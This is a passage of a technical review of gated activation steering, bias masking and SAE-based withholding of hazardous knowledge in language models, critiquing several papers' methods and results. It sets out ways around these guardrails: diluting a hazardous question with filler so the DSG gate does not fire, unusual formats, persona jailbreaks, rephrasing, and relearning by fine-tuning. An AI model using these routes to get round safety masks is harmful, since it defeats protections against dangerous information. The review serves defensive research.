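Dalili and colleagues built interventions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and then tested LLaMA3.1-8B on unrelated tasks. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

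| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA with the nearest-neighbour gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS without a gate | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
| COBRAS with the nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS with the support gate (p = 0.8) | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

Without a gate, COBRAS left the model almost unable to solve school mathematics problems. The support gate restored normal accuracy but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points. The nearest-neighbour gate had similar benefits for all four steering methods that Dalili and colleagues tried.

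The test probably overstates how well the support gate detects unfamiliar topics. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained several worked examples, so they looked quite different from the TruthfulQA prompts. Two other sets of trivia questions used the same instructions as TruthfulQA, and the gate was less able to separate them from it. With p = 0.7, the gate applied an average of 7% of the full strength on GSM8K, but 31% and 50% on the two trivia sets. Some of its success on mathematics may therefore come from detecting the prompt format.

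The nearest-neighbour gate is also hard to set. Its reference distance is a percentile of the distances among the unwanted examples. Moving from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th cut LLaMA's accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 11.6%. In Mistral-7B, the same change left GSM8K accuracy at about 36% and raised the TruthfulQA score from 42.7% to 59.5%. The 98th percentile therefore protected LLaMA's GSM8K accuracy but blocked most of the TruthfulQA gain in Mistral. The support gate responded more gradually, with LLaMA's GSM8K accuracy falling from 49.7% to 43.6% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.9.

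Leaving the mask off when an input is far from every example reduces false alarms but causes more misses. A harmful request in an unusual language or format may be missed this way, and someone trying to evade the mask could look for such a format. Leaving the mask off for unfamiliar inputs is a sensible default if the mask improves tone or accuracy, but if it withholds dangerous information, the operator may prefer to send those inputs to another check.

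### Acting only outside a normal range

A range limit needs no separate detector because it changes an activation only when the value falls outside a normal range. It then moves the value back to the nearest edge of that range.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) apply such a limit to a direction in the hidden state. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. This direction runs from the average over the roles to the average for the model's default assistant character. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it.

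Their method, activation capping, clamps the hidden state along this axis when it leaves the normal range. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the assistant end and τ is the lower limit, a rule of this kind is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·u) u

With τ = 2, a hidden state at 5 on the axis stays the same, and one at 1.5 moves up by 0.5. The correction grows from zero as the position falls below τ, so if an ordinary input produces a state slightly below τ, the state changes only slightly. By contrast, CAST applies its full strength as soon as the score passes the threshold.

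In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted along the axis over a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this. Lu and colleagues report that it also reduced harmful and bizarre replies more generally, including replies to prompts that use a persona to get around the model's safety training, without degrading its capabilities. But asking the model to play a ghost in a story also moves it away from the assistant end, and capping doesn't distinguish this harmless shift from a harmful one.

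A developer could limit single neurons in the same way, but this would work only if the unwanted behaviour produces unusually large or small activations. In the GAPS example, a coordinate averages 1 on wanted text and 3 on unwanted text, with a standard deviation of 1. An upper limit of 3, two standard deviations above the wanted average, would change only 2.3% of the values on wanted text. But it would leave half of the values on unwanted text unchanged and lower the average on unwanted text only from 3 to 2.6.

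## A worked case: reducing bias across a conversation

A chat model may refuse to answer a prejudiced question asked on its own, then express the same prejudice after several turns of hints. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) designed an adaptive mask for this problem in *Context-aware Fairness Evaluation and Mitigation in LLMs*. They published the work in the Findings of ACL in July 2026 as *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*.

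Judge models score each reply for bias, giving a number S, and an attribution method finds the feed-forward neurons that contribute to S. A memory probe compares turns of the conversation and produces a second number, C. A gate then combines S and C into a multiplier for the chosen neurons. The reported results are good, but the printed formula for the gate does the opposite of what the text describes, so it is hard to know what produced those results.

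### Scoring replies and ranking neurons

The main judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and the second is Claude. S is a weighted average of their scores. For a single reply, S ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects criteria such as neutrality, balance and the absence of harmful stereotypes. For a set of replies, S is the proportion that are biased. The gate requires the single-reply score, but the results are given as proportions.

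The system uses integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's contribution to S, and splits that contribution into a part from the current turn and a part carried over from earlier turns. The mask mainly targets neurons with a high carried-over score, such as one that still responds to a stereotype from three turns ago. A neuron that responds to a slur in the latest message would have a high current-turn score instead.

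Each neuron gets one attribution per token, and the system reduces these to a single score in three steps. It takes the highest attribution in each example, averages over examples weighted by the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and then averages over different phrasings of the instruction. Suppose a neuron's attributions on the three tokens of one example are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.7, and its score on a second example is 0.2. If the model gave its answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, these normalize to weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average is 0.50. If a second phrasing gives 0.40, the final score is 0.45.

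The printed equations for these steps have no term for the split between current and carried-over contributions. Nadeem and colleagues write that the two parts adjust the weights, but they don't say how, so other researchers would have to guess.

It is also unclear which output the gradients are computed for. Integrated gradients needs an output that changes smoothly as the activations change, but the judges read finished text, so S has no gradient with respect to a neuron inside Mistral-7B. The attribution must therefore use a substitute, most likely the probability of the model's own answer. A neuron that raises the probability of a biased answer may do the same for any answer on that topic, which is one way the method could select neurons that the model needs.

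The ranking uses the absolute size of each neuron's contribution, so it can also select neurons that reduce bias. In the earlier example, neurons B and C would rank equally, although B suppressed the insulting word and C promoted it. Ranking by signed contributions would avoid this.

The mask acts mostly on neurons in the last 40% of the layers (about the last 13 of Mistral-7B's 32), with a few from earlier layers. Nadeem et al. chose the later layers because earlier research associates them with meaning, long-range dependencies and the memory of a dialogue. You et al., using a different score, found most of their gender neurons in the first three layers. The mask's ablations don't vary the layers, so the best layers for masking gender bias are an open question.

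### The memory probe

C should indicate whether bias persists from one turn to the next, but the paper describes it in three different ways. In the method section, the probe uses pairs of affirmative and negative questions to estimate how strongly the model's neurons preserve biased concepts. In the list of metrics, C is the proportion of texts in which the model has lost no knowledge. In the appendix, the probe compares the activations of the bias neurons in earlier and later turns.

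A high C is therefore bad by the first definition and good by the second. By the third it could be either, because two neutral turns can resemble each other as closely as two biased ones. The appendix treats consistently suppressed neurons as a sign of stability and renewed activation as a warning. But if the probe measures consistency by cosine similarity, as a plot of activations across turns suggests, it can't detect a change in size alone. Activations of (0.1, 0.2) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 1, although the second activations are ten times as large.

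Nadeem and colleagues report that the memory score rises steadily over a conversation. They see this as good for consistency but a risk for bias, since the model carries more of both forward. For the gate, this means C tends to be highest late in the conversation, when accumulated bias is also highest.

### The gate

The printed formula is

g = σ(αS + βC)

where σ is the logistic function that the DSAS probes also use, with α = 1.0 and β = 0.8. The system multiplies the activations by g. When S and C are both 0, g is σ(0) = 0.5, so the gate halves the activations although the judges have found no bias. When both are 1, g is σ(1.8) = 0.86, so the neurons keep 86% of their activations. The printed gate therefore suppresses least when bias is highest.

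It also weakens over a typical conversation. If S stays at 0.4 while C rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

The text describes the reverse. According to the appendix, masking starts when the combined signal exceeds a threshold, strengthens as bias becomes more severe and persistent, and can switch off completely when bias subsides. The multiplier should be close to 0 for biased neurons and 1 for all others. Of the three grades of neuron (core, support and local), the mask suppresses core neurons most.

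One possible explanation is that g is the amount of suppression and the multiplier is 1 − g. This gives the right direction, but the mask would still halve the activations when S and C are 0, so it would never switch off. The formula also needs a threshold. The following is a reconstruction that fits the description, not a formula from the paper:

s = 0 if S + 0.8C ≤ τ, and s = (S + 0.8C − τ) / (1.8 − τ) otherwise

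gᵢ = 1 − wᵢs

Here τ is the threshold, 1.8 is the maximum of S + 0.8C, and wᵢ is the grade of neuron i. A core neuron might have w = 1, a support neuron 0.6 and a local neuron 0.3, while all other neurons have 0. The table shows the fraction of the activation that remains under each of the three versions for a core neuron with τ = 0.4.

| S | C | Printed gate, g | Read as suppression, 1 − g | Reconstruction |
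|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The mistake may be only in the write-up and not in the experiments, since it is easy to confuse a multiplier with an amount of suppression. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check which formula the code uses in the repository the paper links to.

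The paper is also inconsistent about what the gate multiplies. In the pseudocode it is the hidden state. In the appendix it is the output of the feed-forward layer:

h_next = h + g ⊙ FFN(h)

In this formula, g has one entry for each of the 4,096 coordinates of Mistral-7B's hidden state. But the appendix also describes each maskable unit as a single feed-forward neuron, and each of the model's feed-forward layers has 14,336 neurons. To mask neurons, the multipliers have to act before the matrix W_down, not after it. This matters for safety because most of the critical units that Qin and colleagues found were outputs of W_down.

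### What supplies the bias score in live use

According to the appendix, the judges run only offline. Developers generate replies to a large set of prompts and have the judges score them. The developers then choose the neurons and store the masks and activation thresholds. In live use, the system applies the stored masks "conditioned on the dialogue context and memory state". The reported overhead of about 1.3 milliseconds per turn depends on keeping the judges offline.

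However, the gate needs a value of S for the current turn. Without a judge, the source of that value is unclear. Even with a judge, S would come too late, because it is the score of a reply that the model has not yet written.

A developer could obtain S in several ways. The simplest is to use a stored average, but then only C would vary and the gate would no longer respond to bias in the current turn. Running a judge on the previous reply would give a real score, but it would arrive one turn late and require an extra model call. A small classifier on the hidden state, like the probes in DSAS, could estimate S before or during the reply. The system could also use the stored activation thresholds to infer bias from how active the chosen neurons are. That would take little computation, but neurons that detect a stereotype are not always the ones that produce it.

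These choices would give different rates of misses and false alarms. The published results don't show which, if any, the researchers used. If they calculated S with the judges during testing, the results show how well the mask can work with a much better signal than a deployed system would have.

### Results on four benchmarks

Nadeem and colleagues tested the mask on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. They compared it with prompt instructions, output filtering, steering vectors and static pruning, which permanently silences a fixed set of neurons.

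Two of the benchmarks consist of single questions. The first has 62 statements from the Political Compass Test, in English and five languages of Pakistan. Its score is the percentage of replies that match an ideological extreme. The second is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes about age, race and other attributes. FairMT-Bench contains about 10,000 conversations in six categories, including ones where the user tries to persuade the model to abandon a fair answer. F²-Bench includes both single questions and conversations.

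The table shows the percentage of biased replies, averaged over the six languages, attributes or categories in each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | No treatment | Steering vectors | Static pruning | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements, Mistral | 58.3 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| Political statements, DeepSeek | 48.7 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| BBQ, Mistral | 39.6 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 23.3 |
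| BBQ, DeepSeek | 35.2 | 35.4 | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| FairMT-Bench, Mistral | 43.8 | 35.8 | 32.6 | 23.0 |
| FairMT-Bench, DeepSeek | 36.5 | 31.9 | 29.5 | 20.5 |

On F²-Bench, Mistral's average score fell from about 52% to 28% with pruning and 20% with the mask. The mask's advantage over pruning was largest for political statements in the less widely used languages. In Pashto, Mistral's score fell from 75.8% to 54.3% with pruning and 31.0% with the mask. In English, it fell from 46.7% to 21.7% with pruning and 17.3% with the mask.

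The adaptive mask had the lowest score in 40 of the benchmarks' 48 combinations of model and category, including all 12 for political statements. On F²-Bench, the only exception was one combination where pruning scored lower by less than a percentage point. The table shows the other seven combinations where the mask did not have the lowest score.

| Model and category | No treatment | Best other method | Adaptive mask |
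|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BBQ race | 45.9 | 19.8 (steering) | 28.7 |
| Mistral, BBQ gender | 42.8 | 21.5 (pruning) | 26.4 |
| Mistral, BBQ disability | 27.6 | 21.0 (steering) | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek, BBQ appearance | 36.8 | 23.6 (prompt) | 27.6 |
| Mistral, FairMT misinformation | 38.2 | 20.9 (prompt) | 27.3 |
| Mistral, FairMT jailbreak tips | 22.5 | 22.0 (pruning) | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek, FairMT fixed format | 26.1 | 23.5 (pruning) | 29.1 |

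In the last two, the mask did worse than no treatment. In the jailbreak category, where users use tricks to get around safety training, every treatment except pruning made Mistral more biased, and steering vectors nearly doubled its score. A possible reason is that some of the suppressed neurons help the model refuse, but the paper doesn't investigate this. An operator who expects hostile users should test such a mask on jailbreak attempts before using it.

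Over a conversation, bias rose steadily without the mask and more slowly with it. This is the pattern the method is meant to produce, though a fixed mask might produce it too.

A smaller test used Mistral-Small-3.2, a newer model with 24 billion weights. On multi-turn conversations, the mask lowered bias from 38.3% to 23.4% for age, from 33.0% to 26.4% for gender and from 31.7% to 22.0% for appearance. These are relative reductions of 39%, 20% and 31%. The smaller Mistral's average reduction on FairMT-Bench was 47%. The mask beat prompting, filtering and steering in this test, but Nadeem and colleagues don't mention a comparison with static pruning, the strongest competitor on average in the smaller models.

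### Does adapting to the conversation help?

The ablations remove one part of the system at a time. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Version | Knowledge | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| No memory probe | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Static pruning | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

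With static pruning, replies became shorter, vaguer and often off-topic, even when the input was neutral. Without the memory probe, a fixed mask reduced bias in early turns, but later the model refused more often and drifted off the subject. Nadeem and colleagues conclude that the mask has to change as the conversation proceeds.

Static pruning and the full system differ in strength as well as in whether they adapt, so comparing them does not show that adapting the mask preserves more knowledge. Pruning sets the neurons to zero. If the full system used the gate as printed, its multipliers lay between 0.5 and 0.86, so it never suppressed the neurons by more than half. A gentler mask would probably preserve more knowledge whether or not it adapts, as the comparison of halving and zeroing in MPT-7B suggests.

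The version without the memory probe is a closer comparison, since it also uses a fixed mask. But its multiplier is not given, so the difference in strength may remain. The missing experiment would apply a constant multiplier of, say, 0.65 to the same neurons for the whole conversation. If this worked as well as the full system, the developer could fold the mask into the weights and would no longer need the gate or the probe, or need to determine where S comes from.

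The account of static pruning is also inconsistent. In discussing the ablations, Nadeem and colleagues write that permanently zeroing the neurons gave the largest immediate reduction in bias, but in the main results pruning had a lower bias score than the adaptive mask in only 4 of 48 cases. "Immediate" might refer to the first turn of a conversation, but on the two single-question benchmarks pruning had the lower score in only 1 of 24 cases.

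The two descriptions may refer to different sets of neurons. The main text cites an earlier pruning method as the competitor, while the appendix describes the fixed baseline as silencing the neurons ranked highest by the new attribution. If the neurons were the same, it would be surprising if partial suppression reduced bias more than complete removal did. That could happen if removal damaged the model enough to worsen its answers, or if some of the neurons were reducing bias. Either way, the advantage over pruning in the main results is weaker evidence for adaptation than it appears.

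There is better evidence that the chosen neurons matter. Silencing the top 25 reduced the bias score by 0.439, the largest effect in that experiment, while silencing random neurons had little effect. This supports the attribution step, regardless of what the gate does. It also suggests that a few neurons have a large effect on bias, although it doesn't show that they affect only bias.

The ablation table doesn't include the unmasked model, but in a separate comparison, Nadeem and colleagues report that the mask improved knowledge, faithfulness and relevance over no treatment. Dampening neurons adds no knowledge, so the most likely explanations are that the model stayed closer to the subject or that the scoring favours more measured answers. All four benchmarks use material chosen to bring out bias, so they don't measure how often the gate would disturb an ordinary conversation about cooking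 or tax forms.

### How reliable the bias scores are

The same judges help choose the neurons and grade the results. The mask was selected to lower the bias score that GPT-3.5 assigns, so a lower score is expected, and part of the improvement may be specific to that judge. The multi-turn evaluation reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by also using Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

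Nadeem and colleagues checked the scoring in two ways. First, two people labelled 20% of the samples. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was between 0.70 and 0.79 on FairMT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.98 on the political statements. These values show good agreement between the two people, but they don't measure whether the judges agreed with them. Second, Nadeem and colleagues compared the judges' scores with the benchmarks' own measures and found a rank correlation of 0.74. That is high enough to detect large changes in bias, but comparisons between methods a few points apart could still be wrong.

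The largest gains came in languages where GPT-3.5 is probably least reliable as a judge, such as Pashto and Sindhi. If the mask made Mistral's Pashto less coherent, GPT-3.5 might have found less bias because there was less meaning to assess. We can't rule this out from the ablation scores, which are not broken down by language. Having Pashto speakers grade a sample of masked replies for both bias and quality would show whether this happened.

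A model can also get a low score by giving bland answers. In one published example, the output without masking was that left-wing policies always lead to economic collapse, and the output with masking was that left-wing and right-wing policies both have strengths and weaknesses. This is an improvement, but a model that answered every political question that way would score almost perfectly, even on questions where the evidence favours one side. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that masking could hide legitimate perspectives.

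For BBQ, a signed score can reveal overcorrection. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of suppressing bias neurons on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows biases common in society, and a negative score means it shows the opposite biases. A mask that moved the score from 0.4 to −0.4 would reverse the bias without reducing it. The study averages scores for only the 150 stereotypes a model shows most strongly, so it could miss new bias elsewhere. Its scores are not comparable with the percentages of Nadeem and colleagues.

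The printed confidence intervals look too narrow for the political statements. Mistral's masked score in Pashto is 31.0%, with a 95% interval of ±1.5 points. According to the appendix, each of the 62 statements gets one reply. If the judges label each reply as biased or not, the interval should be about ±11.5 points. Graded scores would make it narrower, but it would reach ±1.5 only if the 62 scores were nearly identical. The 23-point gap between pruning and masking in Pashto is still clear with the wider interval, and masking also did better in the other five languages. The gap for DeepSeek in English, 12.5% against 11.2%, is equivalent to less than one statement out of 62.

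## A worked case: withholding hazardous knowledge

Withheld knowledge is easier to score than bias because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, so no judge model is needed. The usual benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Most work on the problem uses unlearning, which trains a model until it answers such questions no better than chance (25%) while keeping its other abilities.

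In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) try to get the same result without changing the weights. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), clamps about 20 SAE features to a large negative value, but only when enough of the text activates them. On Gemma-2-2B, a chat model with about two billion weights, DSG lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to close to chance, with almost no loss of general knowledge. However, the biology test left out questions about ordinary biology, which are the harmless questions most likely to trigger the clamping by mistake.

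### Choosing the features

DSG needs a body of text to withhold and a body of text to keep. For biology, these were research papers with content related to biological weapons, and Wikipedia articles. Muhamed and colleagues ran the model on both and recorded the activations of about 16,000 SAE features at layer 3. Each feature j gets two scores:

F_j = average of z_j² over the tokens to withhold

R_j = average of z_j² over the tokens to keep

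DSG keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio F_j/R_j (about 800), then selects the 20 with the highest F_j. The first step excludes features that ordinary text also activates. The second excludes features that hardly ever fire, such as one that responds only to a single rare word in the hazardous papers. For cybersecurity, keeping the top 10% and then selecting 30 features worked best.

Muhamed and colleagues justify squaring the activations with Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. In a simple Gaussian model of the autoencoder's output, the Fisher information of a feature's output vector is proportional to the average squared activation. If the language model's output also shifts in proportion to the activation, zeroing the feature changes the output distribution by

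‖u_j‖² / (2σ²) × average of z_j²

where u_j is the output's sensitivity to feature j and σ² is the output's variance. The sensitivity cancels in the ratio F_j/R_j, because both scores belong to the same feature. It doesn't cancel when DSG ranks different features by F_j.

The argument also applies to setting a feature to zero, whereas DSG clamps it to −500. A feature with an activation of 10 moves by 510 and one with an activation of 1 moves by 501, so the original activation hardly affects the size of the change. The scores are reasonable for finding features that respond to the topic, but evidence that clamping those features works has to come from the tests.

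### The gate

For a text x, DSG computes the share of tokens that activate any selected feature:

ρ(x) = (tokens that activate at least one selected feature) / (all tokens)

DSG computes ρ for the ordinary texts and sets the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of these values. If a new text scores above τ, DSG sets every selected feature to −500 at every token; otherwise, it changes nothing.

The method it builds on has no such gate. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, discarded features that were often active on ordinary text and, from the rest, selected those most often active on hazardous text. They then used static clamping, which fixes each selected feature at a set value wherever it is active, regardless of the rest of the text. They used negative values because setting the features to zero was ineffective, according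 to Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*.

To see how the two differ, suppose an operator wants a model to withhold what it knows about bread, and τ is 0.20. For simplicity, each word or question mark counts as one token.

| Text | Tokens | Active tokens | ρ | DSG | Static clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long should sourdough rest before baking?" | 8 | 3 (sourdough, rest, baking) | 0.375 | Clamps at all 8 tokens | Clamps at 3 tokens |
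| "She wrote a novel about a baking contest in Paris" | 10 | 1 (baking) | 0.10 | Does nothing | Clamps at 1 token |
| The sourdough question after 92 tokens of an unrelated story | 100 | 3 | 0.03 | Does nothing | Clamps at 3 tokens |

The second text shows the benefit of the gate, since a passing mention of baking does no harm. The third text should have triggered the gate but didn't. Because ρ is an average over the whole text, a user can dilute a question with irrelevant material until ρ falls below the threshold. Muhamed and colleagues report no test of this. Computing ρ over a short moving window would make dilution harder but would also give ordinary text more chances to trigger the gate.

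### The argument for a threshold on ρ

Muhamed and colleagues support the threshold with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Let p_F(x) be the probability of a text among those to withhold and p_R(x) its probability among those to keep. Among all gates with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most target texts is the one that fires when p_F(x)/p_R(x) is highest. These probabilities are unknown for real text, so DSG needs a substitute. If

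p_F(x)/p_R(x) = g(ρ(x))

for some function g that never decreases, then the texts with the highest ρ are also those with the highest ratio, and a threshold on ρ is the best possible gate.

The assumption is strong because it requires two texts with the same ρ to be equally good evidence of a hazardous topic, whichever features they activate and however long they are. Length alone makes this unlikely. Suppose each token of ordinary text has a 2% chance of activating a selected feature, independently of the others. A thousand-token article will nearly always have a ρ between 0.01 and 0.03. But an eight-token prompt has a 15% chance of containing at least one active token, which gives a ρ of at least 0.125. So 15% of ordinary eight-token prompts would exceed a threshold of 0.05 set on long articles.

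Even if the assumption held, the 5% false-alarm rate would apply only to text like the Wikipedia articles. Muhamed and colleagues compared the distribution of ρ on those articles with its distribution on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and found a distance of 0.38 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The false-alarm rates on the two datasets can differ by at most this distance, so the rate on MMLU is guaranteed only to be below about 43%. The real rate was presumably much lower, since MMLU accuracy hardly fell. Using the number of active tokens instead of their share would have raised the distance to 0.88.

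### Results on hazardous questions

Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The unmodified model therefore scores 100% on the 522 biology and 275 cybersecurity questions that remained. The researchers filtered MMLU's general-knowledge questions the same way. For each method, they report the setting with the lowest score on hazardous knowledge among those that kept at least 99% of general knowledge.

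| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 29.64 | 99.34 | 26.74 | 99.73 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 | 88.00 | 99.19 |
| Static clamping | 59.22 | 99.03 | 52.73 | 99.19 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.44 | 99.35 | 98.91 | 99.46 |

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the weights by training the model so that hazardous text produces a hidden state close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces the same hidden state as before. Gradient ascent instead trains the model to predict the hazardous text badly.

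DSG's general-knowledge score in the biology test corresponds to two wrong answers out of 305. Much of this accuracy is due to the gate. When Muhamed and colleagues strongly clamped the same kind of features without it, they also removed the hazardous knowledge, but MMLU accuracy fell, whereas it stayed above 99% with the gate.

When the gate fails to fire on a hazardous question, the knowledge remains fully available. The biology score gives a rough estimate of how often this happened. If the model guesses whenever the gate fires and answers correctly whenever it doesn't, a score of 29.64% implies that the gate missed about 6% of the questions. Part of the difference from the 25% expected from guessing could also be chance, or knowledge that survived the clamping. A user can rephrase a question and try again, so the share of hazardous questions with at least one wording that gets through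 is probably higher.

RMU may compare better with DSG than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to the same model and cut its accuracy on the full set of cybersecurity questions from 37.59% to 27.13%. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, though accuracy on school mathematics fell by four. A model that scored 88% on the 275 questions it knew well and guessed the rest would have an overall accuracy of about 34%, so their version of RMU removed considerably more knowledge. Their learning rate was ten times the one that Muhamed and colleagues kept fixed throughout their RMU search. This doesn't affect DSG's own scores, but poor tuning of RMU may partly explain DSG's lead, especially in cybersecurity.

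### False alarms on legitimate biology

The biology test used four of MMLU's 57 subjects: history, computer science, geography and human ageing. The cybersecurity test replaced computer science with biology. Each test therefore left out the legitimate subject closest to the knowledge being withheld. A gate that fired on every question about cells or genes could still have scored 99% on the biology test.

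Another experiment suggests this problem is real. Muhamed and colleagues built a version of DSG without using any hazardous text. They searched a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology" and took the top 20 results, which include "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology" and "Biological and genetic terms or sequences". With a threshold of 60%, chosen by trying several, this version did better than both RMU and static clamping. None of the descriptions mentions weapons or danger. A gate built from such features can recognise text that is densely biological, but it has little basis for distinguishing a question about a dangerous pathogen from one about photosynthesis.

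The standard version selects features by comparing hazardous papers with Wikipedia articles on all subjects, so it may have the same weakness. Hazardous and harmless research papers share most of their vocabulary, and the comparison favors features that respond to any of it. Using ordinary biology papers as the text to keep would select more specific features and calibrate the threshold on the inputs where false alarms matter most.

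The cybersecurity result also suggests false alarms. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. If the 275 questions in the DSG test contained the same share, a perfectly selective mask would score about 37%, because the model would answer the harmless ones correctly and guess on the rest. DSG scored 26.74%, so it probably blocked most of the harmless questions too.

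How much false alarms matter depends on who uses the model. If hazardous requests are rare, most requests that trigger the gate will be harmless, even at a 5% false-alarm rate. On a service for biology students, the rate could be far higher than 5%.

### News articles and books

The MUSE benchmark is a partial answer, because the text to withhold closely resembles the text to keep. In one half of the benchmark, both are BBC news articles. In the other, the model must withhold the Harry Potter books but keep a fan encyclopedia about them. Muhamed and colleagues first trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B on each collection and then applied DSG with 20 features. The table gives scores for answering questions about the withheld text and the kept text, and for reproducing the withheld text word for word.

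| Collection and method | Questions on withheld text | Word-for-word recall | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, no treatment | 29.51 | 21.15 | 26.78 |
| News, RMU | 26.63 | 9.60 | 26.41 |
| News, DSG | 0.44 | 11.80 | 25.65 |
| Books, no treatment | 33.90 | 15.80 | 35.28 |
| Books, RMU | 32.59 | 14.89 | 37.13 |
| Books, DSG | 1.79 | 8.73 | 37.10 |

DSG almost eliminated correct answers about the withheld text and barely affected those about the retained text. This is good evidence that 20 features can separate closely related material. Word-for-word recall fell by less than half, so the mask was much better at blocking answers than at stopping the model from continuing a memorised passage. DSG also missed the target on MUSE's privacy leakage test, which checks whether an observer can tell that the withheld text was in the training data.

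But the conditions were more favourable than in the biology test. The developer had the retained articles and set the threshold on them, so the false-alarm rate on that material was known in advance. It was about 10% for news, where the threshold was at the 90th percentile, and 5% for books. An operator who withholds hazardous biology can't collect every legitimate biology question beforehand. MUSE shows that DSG can protect a neighbouring subject when the developer has examples of it, but doesn't show what happens to neighbouring subjects the developer didn't include.

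Muhamed and colleagues also used the news articles to simulate four successive removal requests. In one version, DSG added each batch to its running totals and chose a new set of features. In the other, it chose features for each batch separately and used all the sets together. Both versions kept their performance through all four requests, while the methods that retrain the weights got steadily worse. The second version has a drawback that may not show up within four requests. As the list of features grows, more tokens in the retained articles activate at least one, so the threshold (the 90th percentile of ρ on those articles) rises. A text about an early request then has to reach a higher ρ to trigger the gate.

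### Retraining after unlearning

Unlearned knowledge often comes back with a little further training. Muhamed and colleagues tested whether this happens when a customer can fine-tune a model through the provider's service but can't remove the mask. They fine-tuned the model for ten passes through the WMDP biology questions.

| Protection | Accuracy on hazardous biology during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
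| RMU alone | Rose quickly, and finally exceeded that of the fine-tuned original model |
| Mask alone, after fine-tuning | Rose gradually |
| RMU, with the mask after fine-tuning | Stayed near 25% throughout |
| Mask during fine-tuning only | Near 25% for about six passes, then recovered |
| Mask during and after fine-tuning | Near 25% for about seven passes |

The mask keeps working for a while because fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly. The model's hidden states had almost the same directions and lengths before and after training, so the selected features still responded to the same topics. When the mask is also on during fine-tuning, the clamped features are constants, so training can't adjust the weights through them. The model has to learn the answers by another route, which takes longer. MMLU accuracy declined moderately in this case.

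The combination of RMU and the mask withstood fine-tuning best, and neither was enough alone. Muhamed and colleagues tested the combination on only one model and don't explain why it worked better. The model trained on the same questions that it then had to answer, so it could have memorised the answers without recovering any wider knowledge. This made the test harder to withstand, which makes the combination's score near 25% more impressive, but it also means that the rise with the mask alone may overstate how much knowledge returned. Fine-tuning at a tenth of the original learning rate changed little in any configuration, so a provider could limit the rate as an extra precaution.

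Researchers can also train weights to resist relearning, but this can lower the model's general accuracy. *SAUL* (2026) compares several weight-based methods on Zephyr-7B, all tuned to score close to 25% on WMDP. The method designed to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while the others scored between 53.5% and 54.2%.

### A simpler conditional clamp

A separate study, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025), gives some support to conditional clamping, but less to DSG's particular gate. It uses features from layer 7 of the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained as a chat model. Its first method, Clamp Prime, is static clamping with a slightly higher activation threshold, so that very weak activations no longer trigger it. When any of the selected features is active enough, the second method,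 Refusal Clamp, instead clamps a different feature, whose label relates to refusal, to −500.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 58.60 | 57.10 |
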